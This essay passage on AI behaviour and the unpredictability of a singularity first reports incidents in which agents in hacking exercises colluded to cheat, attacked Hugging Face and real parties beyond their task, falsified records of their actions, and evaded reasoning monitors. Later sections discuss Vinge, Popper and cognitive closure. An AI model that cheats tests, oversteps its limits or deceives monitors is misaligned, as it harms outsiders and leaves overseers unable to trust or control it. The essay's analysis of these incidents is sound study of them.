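The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face bears on whether recognising that an act is wrong stops a machine from doing it. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises to do separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many about how to pass by cheating. Around 700 then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the exercises were marked.

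METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded from the agents' written reasoning that they realised the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and were generally inclined to help one another. Some risked failing their own exercise so that the others could learn something. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out.

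Motivational internalists can reply that the agents never sincerely judged the attack wrong, or that stronger motives outweighed the judgement. Neither reply supports the hope that moral knowledge will restrain machines. A defender of the argument from moral truth would have to say that a superintelligence would understand more deeply that such an act is wrong.

The agents also differed from the single-minded paperclip maker by giving up some of their own interests to help their peers. People usually admire such sacrifice, but here it made the harm to outsiders worse. A machine could learn a real moral virtue from its training but apply it to the wrong group.

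The rate of 700 out of 1,200 cannot be assumed to hold for AI agents in general, because the 1,200 were a small minority of the agents that OpenAI started, and many had found the group while looking for ways to cheat. About 95% of the attackers were copies of a single research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The designers estimate that 30–40% of the exercises could not be solved in the permitted way, which gave many agents a strong incentive to cheat. Training may also have contributed directly. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, but METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose.

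METR's account also has weaknesses, most of which METR points out. Its team had six days at OpenAI and far more material than people could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR did not notice them lying but could not rule out that they had misled it. The attacking agents had falsified some of their own actions in about 7% of the records, though the falsified actions METR found were only small tests.

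### Whether newer models behave better

Comparisons between successive models show no simple trend. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published tests of how often five models cheated in hacking exercises with clear rules. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1%, and its Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from 475 runs, so chance could easily have moved it by about three percentage points either way, enough to account for most of the difference between the OpenAI models.

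Anthropic's models did better in these tests, but one of them did much worse in another. AISI ran a different hacking exercise 122 times, with agents based on several models. It found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

The instructions may have been partly to blame. OpenAI notes that AISI had told the agents which simulated networks they could attack and named several systems as off limits, but had not explained what they were allowed to do on the open internet. The programmer Simon Willison found the outcome entirely unsurprising, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that block misuse. He is right that the test was poorly contained, but a trustworthy agent would leave strangers alone even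 if nothing prevented it from attacking them, so the results still count against the models. It is harder to establish why Mythos 5 behaved as it did, and AISI published a separate investigation of that question in October.

AISI also reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Taken alone, this suggests that the models' conduct got worse from one generation to the next.

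But a model may complete more attacks because it is more willing to attack or because it is more skilled. Suppose an older model and a newer one each attempt an attack in 50% of runs, and the older model succeeds in 20% of its attempts and the newer one in 60%. They then complete attacks in 10% and 30% of runs. The newer model is better at hacking, but its values are no worse. Its victims are still worse off, as with the pill-selling hospital system.

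OpenAI, however, says its own tests show that Astra is less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In a simulation with 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 serious warnings and Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. If Sol faced the same number of tasks, that is about 6 per 10,000 for Astra and 13 per 10,000 for Sol. Astra received more warnings than Sol for one kind of behaviour, searching for passwords and other credentials.

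Both sets of results can be correct, because a model may behave better than its predecessor on most ordinary tasks and worse in a rare situation that rewards an attack. Which result matters more depends on how often such situations arise and how much damage an attack does, and an average over tens of thousands of tasks shows neither. Socket, a security company, similarly says that good results in the tested settings do not show that Astra will respect its limits everywhere.

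Anthropic's review of its own incidents is more reassuring, although Anthropic had an interest in the result. Its Claude models had reached real systems in four incidents during security tests. Anthropic says the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. If so, the incidents do not show that the models would knowingly attack a real system. Anthropic also searched a large collection of other transcripts, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case of similar or greater severity. The review did not cover AISI's incident with Mythos 5.

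Greater capability also makes good conduct harder to measure. A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being graded. OpenAI tracks this by looking for cases where a model reasons about its grading or monitoring and then undermines the test, but it can count only those where the model writes that reasoning down. OpenAI also found that models like Astra could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, though mostly when researchers had told them to try. If measured misconduct falls from one model to the next, the newer model may therefore behave better, or it may be better at detecting when it is being monitored.

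### Correcting bad conduct

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* gives more direct evidence that people can improve a model's behavior without making it less capable. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents work on ten known faults, including deception, flattery of users, and obedience to users who try to trick a model into breaking its rules. The agents proposed and tested training methods and data, trying to improve several safety scores at once while largely preserving the model's general abilities.

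The agents found improvements for all ten faults, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. The agents tested their ideas repeatedly, so their advantage may come as much from the number of attempts as from the quality of the ideas.

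Betley's experiment made a model's behavior worse while leaving most of its abilities intact, and Chen and colleagues improved behavior in much the same way. Behavior in present systems therefore seems to depend more on the details of training than on capability. This fits the view that behavior and capability can vary independently, at least within the range researchers have tested. A superintelligence might differ from today's models in much more than size, and nobody has tested whether these methods would work on one.

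*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives reasons to expect trouble even before that point. Chen and colleagues worked on faults that existing tests can measure, but much alignment research has no such test, so people have to judge whether an argument for a system's safety is sound. Training rewards AI agents for work that reviewers accept, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss. These mistakes may also differ from human ones, and some of the agents' arguments may be too difficult for people to assess.

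The paper also warns that AI systems with similar training may all make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If the reviewers are three copies of one model that tend to miss the same flaws, that chance could be as high as 10%, and their agreement would give people false confidence.

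One proposed remedy is to train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that their good habits carry over to tasks that people cannot. The experiments on emergent misalignment show that habits can carry over surprisingly far. But GPT-4o's bad habits came from code that its trainers had deliberately made insecure, and a company that overlooked similar faults in its own training data would not know to look for bad habits.

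## The case that the world after a singularity cannot be foreseen

Vinge thought that evidence from the present would stop being a guide to the future once minds more intelligent than humans existed. He came to this view partly by writing fiction. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee with artificially amplified intelligence, and the obvious sequel would be about the first amplified human. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, quotes his recollection that he once tried to write something similar and the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

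Vinge thought other writers had the same trouble. In his 1983 *Omni* piece, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he wrote that a story set more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between if its world is to remain intelligible. His 1993 essay, also published as *What is the Singularity?* (Vinge, 1993), describes "an opaque wall across the future" facing writers who tried to work out what technology would do. He wrote that they had once put their wildest ideas millions of years away, but that their most careful extrapolations now led to the unknowable in the near future, before people had built even an interplanetary empire. Vinge's own *Across Realtime* doesn't describe the event. According to the Long Now Foundation, its characters spend a period cut off from time, and the central mystery is what happened to everybody else.

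Science fiction writers' difficulty imagining the world after a singularity is weak evidence that it can't be forecast. A novelist has to supply a character's actual plans and remarks, so she can't easily write one who is much more intelligent than she is. A forecaster can say something useful without those details. The older stories about galactic empires weren't reliable forecasts either, so writers may only have noticed how little they had always known about the future.

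Vinge's argument is stronger than this evidence for it. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Technology will create minds more intelligent than any human mind.
2. Those minds will then drive events, and they will do so much faster than people can.
3. People's models of the future are models of what humans discover, want and do.
4. So the models will stop working.

In a 2001 interview with *Locus*, also quoted in the dictionary, Vinge relied mainly on the second step. He said the future would be in some sense unknowable because "the creative impetus would not be from us". The third step is too broad, since people's model of the tides doesn't depend on human wishes. But it covers most of what people care about, such as who governs and whether anyone has to work.

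### The black-hole metaphor

In 1983 Vinge compared the singularity to the centre of a black hole, but later writers often compare it to an event horizon instead, as Yudkowsky did when he named one of his three schools of thought about the singularity. In physics, the two limit knowledge in different ways.

No light or other signal can escape from inside the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole, so people outside can never observe what happens there. They can still calculate a good deal about it, because general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, works as well just inside the horizon as just outside. The theory implies that an astronaut could fall through the horizon of the giant black hole at the centre of the Milky Way without noticing anything special, and would then reach the centre within about a minute.

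At the singularity itself, the equations give infinite density and stop yielding sensible answers. The Long Now Foundation quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking as writing that the laws of science and people's ability to predict the future would break down there. Many physicists expect that a better theory, combining gravity with quantum mechanics, will replace the infinity with something finite. If they are right, the singularity marks the limit of a particular theory and doesn't show that the place is unknowable.

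Vinge's definition, a point where people must discard their old models, therefore fits the singularity better than the horizon metaphor does. A horizon would add little to his argument, because forecasters can never observe the future and always predict it from what they already know. The metaphor also leaves open whether people could find a better model to replace the ones that fail, which depends on what stops them from predicting.

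### Events too fast to follow

Vinge supported his claim about speed with a comparison to evolution. Animals can solve problems, but often no faster than natural selection does. Humans can test ideas in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such tests much faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left animals. Developments once expected in a million years, if ever, might then arrive within a century.

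Speed alone does not make a result unpredictable. A charge in a quarry explodes too quickly for anyone to follow, but the engineer who placed it has calculated beforehand roughly how much rock will fall. People could likewise foresee how an intelligence explosion would end, even if they lost track of it while it was happening.

But speed does reduce how far ahead a forecast reaches. If people can foresee 20 years of change at the present pace, and change becomes ten times as fast, their forecasts cover only two years. Speed also magnifies small mistakes. Suppose one forecaster thinks some ability of AI systems doubles every four months and another thinks it doubles every five. After five years, the first expects it to have grown 32,768-fold and the second 4,096-fold, so their forecasts differ by a factor of eight. If the doubling times were four and five *years*, the forecasts would differ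 by only about 19% at that point.

People can predict some systems only by simulating them. Lohse (2024), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, discusses a model by the economist Thomas Schelling in which two types of resident live on a grid. A resident moves if too many neighbours, say more than 70%, are of the other type. The residents end up in separate neighbourhoods, but nobody can work out the final map from the rules without going through the moves. The philosopher Mark Bedau doubted that running such a simulation counts as prediction. Lohse replies that it does, because a computer can produce the result before it happens in the real world.

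His reply depends on people having a computer that runs faster than the events, which they might not have during an intelligence explosion. The events would include the work of the fastest computers in existence, and no computer can, in general, simulate itself in full faster than it runs. That rules out a detailed advance simulation but still allows a rough forecast. Someone who has run Schelling's model a few times can be confident that separate neighbourhoods will form, without knowing where. As Lohse points out, no one in the philosophy of social science expects to predict exactly what an organisation will do on a given day.

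### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper made a more general argument against forecasting. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), written with Marxists in mind, he attacked theories that claim to predict the future of human society from laws of history. As McDonough (2021) explains in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, Popper reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, because that would mean knowing today what people will learn only later. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history.

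McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who predicted that growing populations would run out of food. Malthus used the best knowledge of his day, but he could not have known what people would later learn about farming. A singularity would presumably make forecasting much harder, because machines might add more knowledge in a year than people had added in a century.

Popper admitted that this short argument is not a proof. He said that he had a separate, formal proof that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the book, quotes his description of that proof. Popper took the result to apply to whole societies too, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. The result is about self-prediction, so it does not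 stop a more powerful mind from predicting a weaker one. A superintelligence might foresee what human scientists were about to discover, while they had no idea what it would discover.

The main objection is that Popper's decisive step is true only by definition. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* compares him to a professor who tells his students that they won't know all the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answer to a question he doesn't know the answer to. That is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, if "future knowledge" means whatever people don't know yet, they can't already know it, but that doesn't show that there will be a lot of it or that it will change the outcome. The article accepts that this is a good bet, given how much past knowledge nobody anticipated, but it isn't logically proven.

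People can also know something about the future without knowing everything about it. A few people at the start of the 20th century predicted television without knowing how to build one. A Marxist could accept that many discoveries are unforeseeable and still hold that capitalism will collapse whatever they turn out to be. Popper's logic alone does not refute her, though she would need good evidence for her claim.

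The philosopher Herbert Marcuse raised a different objection in *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws* (Marcuse, 1959), his review of Popper's book for *Partisan Review*. He argued that scientific knowledge influences history only when a society accepts it, and that a society accepts what fits its needs and abilities. People can observe those needs, so they can project trends. This objection is less convincing for a superintelligence, which might discover a new way to make materials and use it at once, whether or not human society needed it.

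Popper accepted predictions of the form "if X happens, Y will happen", but rejected prophecy, the claim that Y will happen whatever else does. He said astronomers can prophesy eclipses only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, and that modern society is none of these things. Many claims about AI are conditional predictions of the kind he accepted. For instance, Heylighen warned that if people allow AI agents to copy themselves, the copies that spread best will survive. Someone can make that prediction without knowing what the agents will invent.

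Making a prediction can also change the outcome. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx, learn where their system was weak, and act to prevent the revolution. Forecasts of a disastrous singularity might likewise help prevent it if they persuaded people to be more careful. This makes it harder to predict what will happen, but it is a reason to make conditional forecasts, since people can act on those.

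Popper's argument also applies to any period in which people learn something important. Someone in 1900 could not foresee the discoveries of the next hundred years, but some of her forecasts could still have been right. Lagerspetz (2004), in *Predictability and the growth of knowledge*, defends Popper against some of his critics but concludes that Popper's argument itself rests on a weak form of historicism. This may be because Popper has to assume that knowledge will keep growing and shaping history, which is already a modest prediction about history.

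### Predicting a stronger player

The argument most specific to a singularity is that nobody can predict the choices of a better mind without matching it. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5 in 1997 (Regan, 2017, *Chess and Informatics*). Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. Its programmers were weaker players than Deep Blue, so they could not have predicted its moves exactly. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends the point to any field too complicated for perfect play.

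A reader of that page objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program on paper. This is right in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At one position a minute, a person would need about 68,000 years to reproduce three minutes of its search.

Another exception is noughts and crosses, where an adult already knows the best moves, so a superintelligence could not surprise her with a better one. Even in chess, a beginner can often predict that a grandmaster will recapture when their queen is taken. The argument shows only that a weaker player must fail to predict some of the moves, though those may well be the ones that decide the game.

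A person can know who will win a game without being able to predict the moves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky cannot tell such strong players apart by their moves, so he would guess the same next move for either man. Yet he expects Kasparov to win. He calls this state of mind *Vingean uncertainty*. As people become more certain that a player is good, they become less able to predict the player's moves and more able to predict the result.

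The LessWrong article sharpens the idea with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. At each turn, an observer estimates how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought poor, she suspects that it is better than she realized, whereas she assumes that the same move from RandomBlue is a random blunder.

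Chess ratings show how confident she can be about the result. Under the Elo system, a win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>).

| Rating gap *d* | Stronger player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

A chess player rated 800 points above an opponent should take about 99 points from 100 games. A beginner who guessed at random among 20 legal moves each turn would have roughly 1 chance in 10<sup>52</sup> of naming the next 40 moves correctly, but could be almost sure who would win. This confidence depends on a large rating gap. Deep Blue's score of 3.5 out of 6 corresponds to a gap of only about 58 points, and nobody could have been sure of the result beforehand. If several superintelligences of similar strength opposed one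 another, people could not tell which would win even if they knew each one's goals.

### When nobody knows the goal

The chess example works because everyone knows the players are trying to win. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* makes this point by comparing Kasparov with a pinball machine. Someone who knows how likely the ball is to bounce left or right at each point can work out that it will reach the bottom. But to predict the result of Kasparov's game, an observer who knows the probabilities for each of his moves must also know what he is trying to do.

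Suppose that two equally good teams are playing, and a far stronger player secretly chooses the moves for one of them. An observer gives probability *p* that he is helping White. If *E* is the expected score of the team he helps, then White's expected score is

*p* × *E* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *E*).

If the observer has no idea which team the helper is on, *p* is 0.5 and White's expected score is 0.5, however strong he is. His skill makes the game much more one-sided, but the observer still can't say who will win. If she is 90% sure that he is helping White, White's expected score is about 0.71 when he adds 200 rating points and about 0.89 when he adds 800. As his strength increases further, White's expected score approaches 0.9, the probability she assigns to his helping White.

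Whether people can foresee a good outcome depends partly on whether intelligence leads to benevolence. If a superintelligence could get nearly anything it wanted, the chance of a good result for people would be close to the chance that it wanted one. According to the orthogonality thesis, people could not tell what it wanted from how intelligent it was, so they would need other evidence, such as how its makers trained it. If intelligence instead led reliably to benevolence, people could expect a good result even without knowing what that result would look like.

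Real life is also less predictable than chess because people care how a goal is reached, whereas chess spectators mostly care who wins. Suppose a city asks a superintelligence for clean air, and everyone is certain that clean air is the machine's only goal. They can predict that the air will be clean, but not whether the machine will replace the city's cars or remove its inhabitants, which matters to them much more. So knowing a machine's goal is enough to predict a good outcome only if the goal covers everything people care about.

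The rules of chess also limit what a player can do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. People could not rule out actions in this way for a superintelligence in the wider world, because nobody has a complete list of the actions available to it.

### How much of the argument survives

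People can't foresee in detail how a superintelligence would reach its goals or what it would discover on the way. They therefore can't write a reliable dated timetable of life after a singularity, and most science fiction set in that period is probably unreliable as a forecast too. But a world with smarter minds needn't be completely unpredictable, since even a beginner can predict that Deep Blue will beat him at chess.

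People cannot foresee what a superintelligence would bring about as long as they cannot tell what its goals are. This ignorance differs from the kind Popper described, because a machine's goal may already exist when people ask about it, and researchers might find ways to detect it. Even partial evidence about the goal would justify rough odds. To defend the stronger claim that no odds are justified, one would have to show that people can learn nothing relevant about such a machine's goals, or that they lack the concepts to understand them.

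## The analogy of failing to perceive what one has no concept for

According to a popular story, indigenous people could not see the first European ships that reached their shores because nothing in their experience had prepared them for anything so large and strange. If that can happen, people today might look at an approaching singularity and not notice it. The story is a simple version of the claim that people lack the concepts to understand what a superintelligence would do, and so have no grounds for assigning any odds to it.

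### The invisible ships

The columnist Barry Evans writes that the ships are Cook's, Columbus's or Magellan's, depending on who tells the story. *What the Bleep Do We Know!?*, a 2004 film that mixes quantum physics with spirituality, brought the story to a large audience. In its version, the ships are Columbus's, and a shaman notices ripples on the water and keeps looking until he can make out the ships. He tells the others, who trust him and then see the ships too. Columbus's own log, which survives in a later summary, describes islanders swimming out to his boats with parrots and cotton thread on the day he landed.

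Evans thinks the story began with Joseph Banks, the botanist on James Cook's voyage to Australia. The passage is in *Journal of Joseph Banks (transcript)*, from the State Library of New South Wales. Cook's ship passed within a quarter of a mile of four men fishing from canoes as it entered Botany Bay on 28 April 1770. Banks wrote that "they scarce lifted their eyes from their employment", and he was almost inclined to think that they had neither seen nor heard the ship. He attributed this to their concentration and the noise of the surf, and did not suggest that a ship was too strange for them to see.

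Other people described in the same day's entry plainly saw the ship. About ten left their fire and climbed a small hill with a good view of it. Some followed one of the ship's boats along the shore, and two men painted with white stripes brandished weapons. An old woman carrying sticks "often lookd at the ship" but seemed neither surprised nor worried.

Banks hoped that people who took so little notice of the ship would take equally little notice of a landing, but two men with lances came down to the rocks and spent a quarter of an hour waving away a party of thirty or forty. Cook wrote that everyone "except 2 Men" had made off as the boats approached. When the British fired at the two men, the older one fetched a shield, and both threw lances before they ran. The next day, according to Cook's journal for April 1770, a group of 16 or 18 came boldly to within 100 yards of the sailors collecting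 water.

The people at Botany Bay saw the ship, and many of them ignored it until its crew tried to land. It is harder to know what they took it for, because nobody on board understood their language. Evans suggests that they lived on the edge of survival and ignored whatever neither threatened nor fed them. But food can't have been very scarce there, since Banks's party caught more fish in the bay than the whole crew could eat. The fishermen may have ignored the ship because they were cautious or busy.

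The journal does contain a good example of expectations affecting what someone saw, but the observer was Banks himself. On 22 April he looked through a telescope at five people on a distant beach, and they seemed "enormously black". He admitted that he and his companions had got this idea from a book by the explorer William Dampier, and had imagined they could see the colour "when we could scarce distinguish whether or not they were men".

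The story is also hard to believe as a general account of seeing. If people could see only things they already had concepts of, they could never learn a new concept by looking, and babies would never learn to see anything.

People at Botany Bay did fail to foresee that a British fleet would arrive eighteen years after Cook's visit to found a prison colony. Even a perfect view of his ship would not have told them that. They may well have understood that strangers could take their land, since two of them fought to stop a landing, but they lacked information about Britain. Their failure to foresee the colony is a better comparison for people who wonder what will follow from AI, but it is an ordinary difficulty in forecasting, and more information would reduce it.

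### The red six of spades

There is better evidence that expectations can delay recognition. In *On the Perception of Incongruity*, Bruner and Postman (1949) showed playing cards in brief flashes to 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe. Each student saw five cards, one to four of which had the wrong colour, such as a black three of hearts or a red six of spades. The experimenters showed each card three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to one second. After every flash, the student reported what they had seen. A card counted as recognised after two correct answers in a row.

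Students needed to see a normal card for 28 milliseconds on average to recognise it, and a trick card for 114. They recognised every normal card within 350 milliseconds, but only 89.7% of the trick cards within one second. Recognition became much faster once they had seen a few trick cards.

| What the student had already seen | Average time needed to recognise a trick card |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 360 ms |
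| Normal cards only | 420 ms |
| One trick card | 230 ms |
| Two or three trick cards | 84 ms |

These averages do not fit the overall figure of 114 milliseconds. No student saw more than four trick cards, so at most half of the trick cards can have been the third or fourth that a student saw. Even if half were, the plain average of the figures in the table would be about 190 milliseconds. Bruner and Postman must have calculated the two sets of figures differently, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact times.

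All but one of the students sometimes reported a trick card as a normal one, often with confidence. For example, they saw a red six of spades as a normal six of spades or as the six of hearts. Half of them saw compromise colours on the red trick cards, such as purple, or "lighter than black, blacker than red". Sixteen became confused at some point. The most confused student, after seeing a red spade for 300 milliseconds, could no longer tell whether it was a spade or a heart, and was "not even sure now what a spade looks like!"

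Some students sensed that something was wrong before they could tell what it was. Six complained that the symbols were pointing the wrong way. They had noticed a real clue, because they were calling a red spade a heart, and spades point the opposite way from hearts. Four of the six later recognised the card, but the other two never did. One student called a black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row.

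Bruner and Postman concluded that people resist seeing what they do not expect. Students did better after seeing more trick cards, but Bruner and Postman admitted that this could also be due to more practice with the apparatus. Practice is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since students who had practised only on normal cards did no better with their first trick card.

*Playing Cards with Thomas Kuhn*, by Horner and Tung (2011), disputes the idea that people resist incongruities. Kuhn, a philosopher of science, had used the card experiment as a model of how scientists come to recognise results that do not fit their theories. FORRT's atlas of replications, in its entry *On the Perception of Incongruity*, lists Horner and Tung's work as the only replication of the original study and gives the outcome as "mixed". The entry quotes their conclusion that the findings are "inconsistent with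 an interpretation of resistance to incongruities".

A sensible guesser would make many of the same mistakes without any resistance. Suppose that a student glimpses a red card whose symbols look like spades. In so short a flash, real spades look like spades 90% of the time, and hearts look like spades 10% of the time. If she thinks that only one red card in 1,000 has spades on it, the chance that this is a red spade is

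(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.1),

or about 0.9%. She should answer "hearts". Once she has seen several trick cards and thinks that half of the red cards have spades on them, the same glimpse makes a red spade 90% likely. This would explain why recognition became faster, but not why one student gave the same wrong answer 44 times, some of them after long looks.

In either case, the lesson for forecasters concerns how much evidence they should need before believing that an unfamiliar event is happening. Someone who considers a singularity extremely unlikely will explain away early signs of it, and may be reasoning correctly from her starting assumptions. But she will go wrong if she never revisits those assumptions as the signs accumulate.

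### Failing to notice, misclassifying and being unable to conceive

The ships story does not distinguish between several kinds of failure. A person can fail to notice something that she would recognise at once if she attended to it. In a 1999 experiment, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to watch a video and count the passes between basketball players. About half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game, although they all knew what a gorilla was. Banks suspected the fishermen of a similar failure, which someone can usually correct by pointing.

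Misclassifying something differs from failing to perceive it, because the person notices the thing but takes it for something else. The students in Bruner and Postman's experiment misclassified red spades, but they already knew what red was and what a spade was, and only had to combine the two. Their mistakes are therefore no evidence about what happens to people who lack a concept.

People can lack a concept and still be able to learn it. Nobody in 1770 had the concept of a radio wave, but a clever person of the time could have learned it from a good teacher. As far as anyone can tell, a baby born 10,000 years ago could have grown up to study physics if a modern family had raised her.

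The strongest claim is that there are things a mind can never grasp, no matter how long it looks or who explains them. Only this claim would justify comparing people to observers who are permanently blind to what is in front of them, and neither the ships nor the playing cards provide an example of it.

### Vinge's goldfish

Vinge made the strong claim with a comparison that More quotes in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. Someone who brought Mark Twain to 1997 in a time machine could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, and Vinge thought Twain would love it. A goldfish given the same explanation would be "permanently clueless". Previous technology has made the future strange in the way 1997 would be strange to Twain, but Vinge thought a singularity would make people more like the goldfish.

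The analogy goes further than the claim that nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do. Twain could not have predicted 1997, but he could have understood it afterwards. The goldfish cannot understand the world even when surrounded by it, and more time would not help, just as it does not help the sped-up dog's mind in Vinge's 1993 essay.

Vinge sometimes put the point less strongly. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he described what lies beyond a singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", which leaves room for knowing something about it. He suggested that the rise of humans among the animals is perhaps the closest analogy.

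Vinge added a qualification in a 2008 interview, published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024). If the transition takes years, people may become smarter along the way, and it may not matter that they couldn't have understood it as they are now. He recalled that the robotics researcher Hans Moravec had told him much the same in 1982. Moravec agreed with everything except the word "singularity", because he expected to take part. "I intend to ride that curve", he said, and he thought what was going on would be quite clear to him.

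Moravec's answer helps only people who can improve their minds quickly enough. Vinge also discussed a transition lasting about a hundred hours, which would be too fast for anyone to keep up with. He found this possibility very scary, and more plausible than most of his friends did. Even in a slow transition, people have to decide whether to start it with minds that can't yet understand the result.

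A goldfish is less ignorant than the comparison suggests. It cannot understand money or employment, but it can learn that food tends to arrive when a person approaches the tank. It can therefore make a useful prediction about a far more intelligent being without a theory of what that being is thinking. People also have a large advantage over goldfish, because they can suspect that there are things they do not understand, ask about them, and take precautions.

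The comparison also assumes what it is meant to show. Vinge may be right that people stand to a superintelligence as a goldfish stands to people, but they might instead stand to it as Twain stands to a modern engineer, with much to learn but able to learn it. The superintelligence's greater intelligence does not settle which comparison is right, since it could also make the superintelligence better at teaching people.

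### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn stated the strong claim precisely in his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* He called a mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. The property can still be real. A property closed to a rat may be open to a monkey, and one closed to a monkey may be open to a person.

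The linguist Noam Chomsky points out that rats can learn many mazes, but not one in which the right turns follow the prime numbers. Although a rat can see every wall and run down every passage, it will never find the pattern because it cannot form the concept of a prime. Closure of this kind does not depend on eyesight, so the fact that people saw Cook's ship is not evidence against it.

McGinn thought that people cannot understand the explanation of consciousness. He argued that some property of the brain must explain it, but that people have only two ways to look for this property. Introspection shows them their experiences but not the brain. Studying the brain shows them tissue and electrical activity, and any further properties they infer will be of the same physical kind. In his view, neither method can reveal how the brain and experience are linked.

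Daniel Dennett objected that a monkey is not baffled by questions about electrons, because it cannot understand the questions. People, unlike the monkey, can ask what explains consciousness or what a superintelligence will do. This is a good reason to distrust the comparison with animals, but understanding a question does not guarantee that one can understand its answer. Ancient people could ask why the sun shines, but the answer required nuclear physics, which their descendants eventually developed.

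Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that some truths may be beyond human understanding. He pointed out that some people can never understand things that others know. Someone whose mental age will always be nine, for example, cannot understand general relativity. Nagel then imagined a world in which everyone was like this. Relativity would still be true there, although nobody could ever understand it. If one of these people suspected that some truths were beyond them all, he would be right.

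Nagel thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if ordinary adults were the first minds with no such limits. His argument makes it reasonable to believe that there are some truths people cannot grasp, but it doesn't indicate how many, or whether they include anything people need to know about a superintelligence.

### Whether any thought is beyond translation

In his 1974 paper *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Donald Davidson argued against the idea that minds could have wholly different sets of concepts. He treated a set of concepts as something a language expresses, and held that two languages express the same concepts if they translate into each other. A truly alien set of concepts would therefore have to belong to a language that is largely true but cannot be translated into ours. He argued that nobody can make sense of the idea of such a language.

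Davidson started from how people explain what makes a sentence true. An English speaker would say that the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and the second half of that explanation translates the German. Davidson thought that people have no grasp of truth in a language apart from this kind of translation, and no way to recognise that a creature is speaking, rather than making noises, except by interpreting much of what it says and finding much of it sensible. So no evidence could show that a creature was speaking truly in a wholly untranslatable language.

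Nagel's example is a serious problem for this argument. A philosopher in the world of permanent nine-year-olds could reason as Davidson does and conclude that there are no truths their language cannot express. He would be wrong, because their language cannot express relativity. Davidson can reply that his target is a complete failure of translation, and that physicists share very many ordinary beliefs with nine-year-olds. But this reply concedes that partial closure is possible. A superintelligence might agree with people about tables, rivers and the date, and still have a few very important thoughts that people could never follow.

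Davidson's argument also depends on treating the machine as a speaker. If nobody can interpret what goes on inside the machine, he could say that people have no reason to call it thought. But intelligence here means the ability to reach goals, so the machine could still defeat people at whatever it was doing, whether or not they call its internal states "concepts".

He is more reassuring about AI systems that resemble present ones, which learn from human writing. These systems can already answer in human languages, so they are not wholly alien to people. But it is hard to find out whether their words match whatever guides their behaviour.

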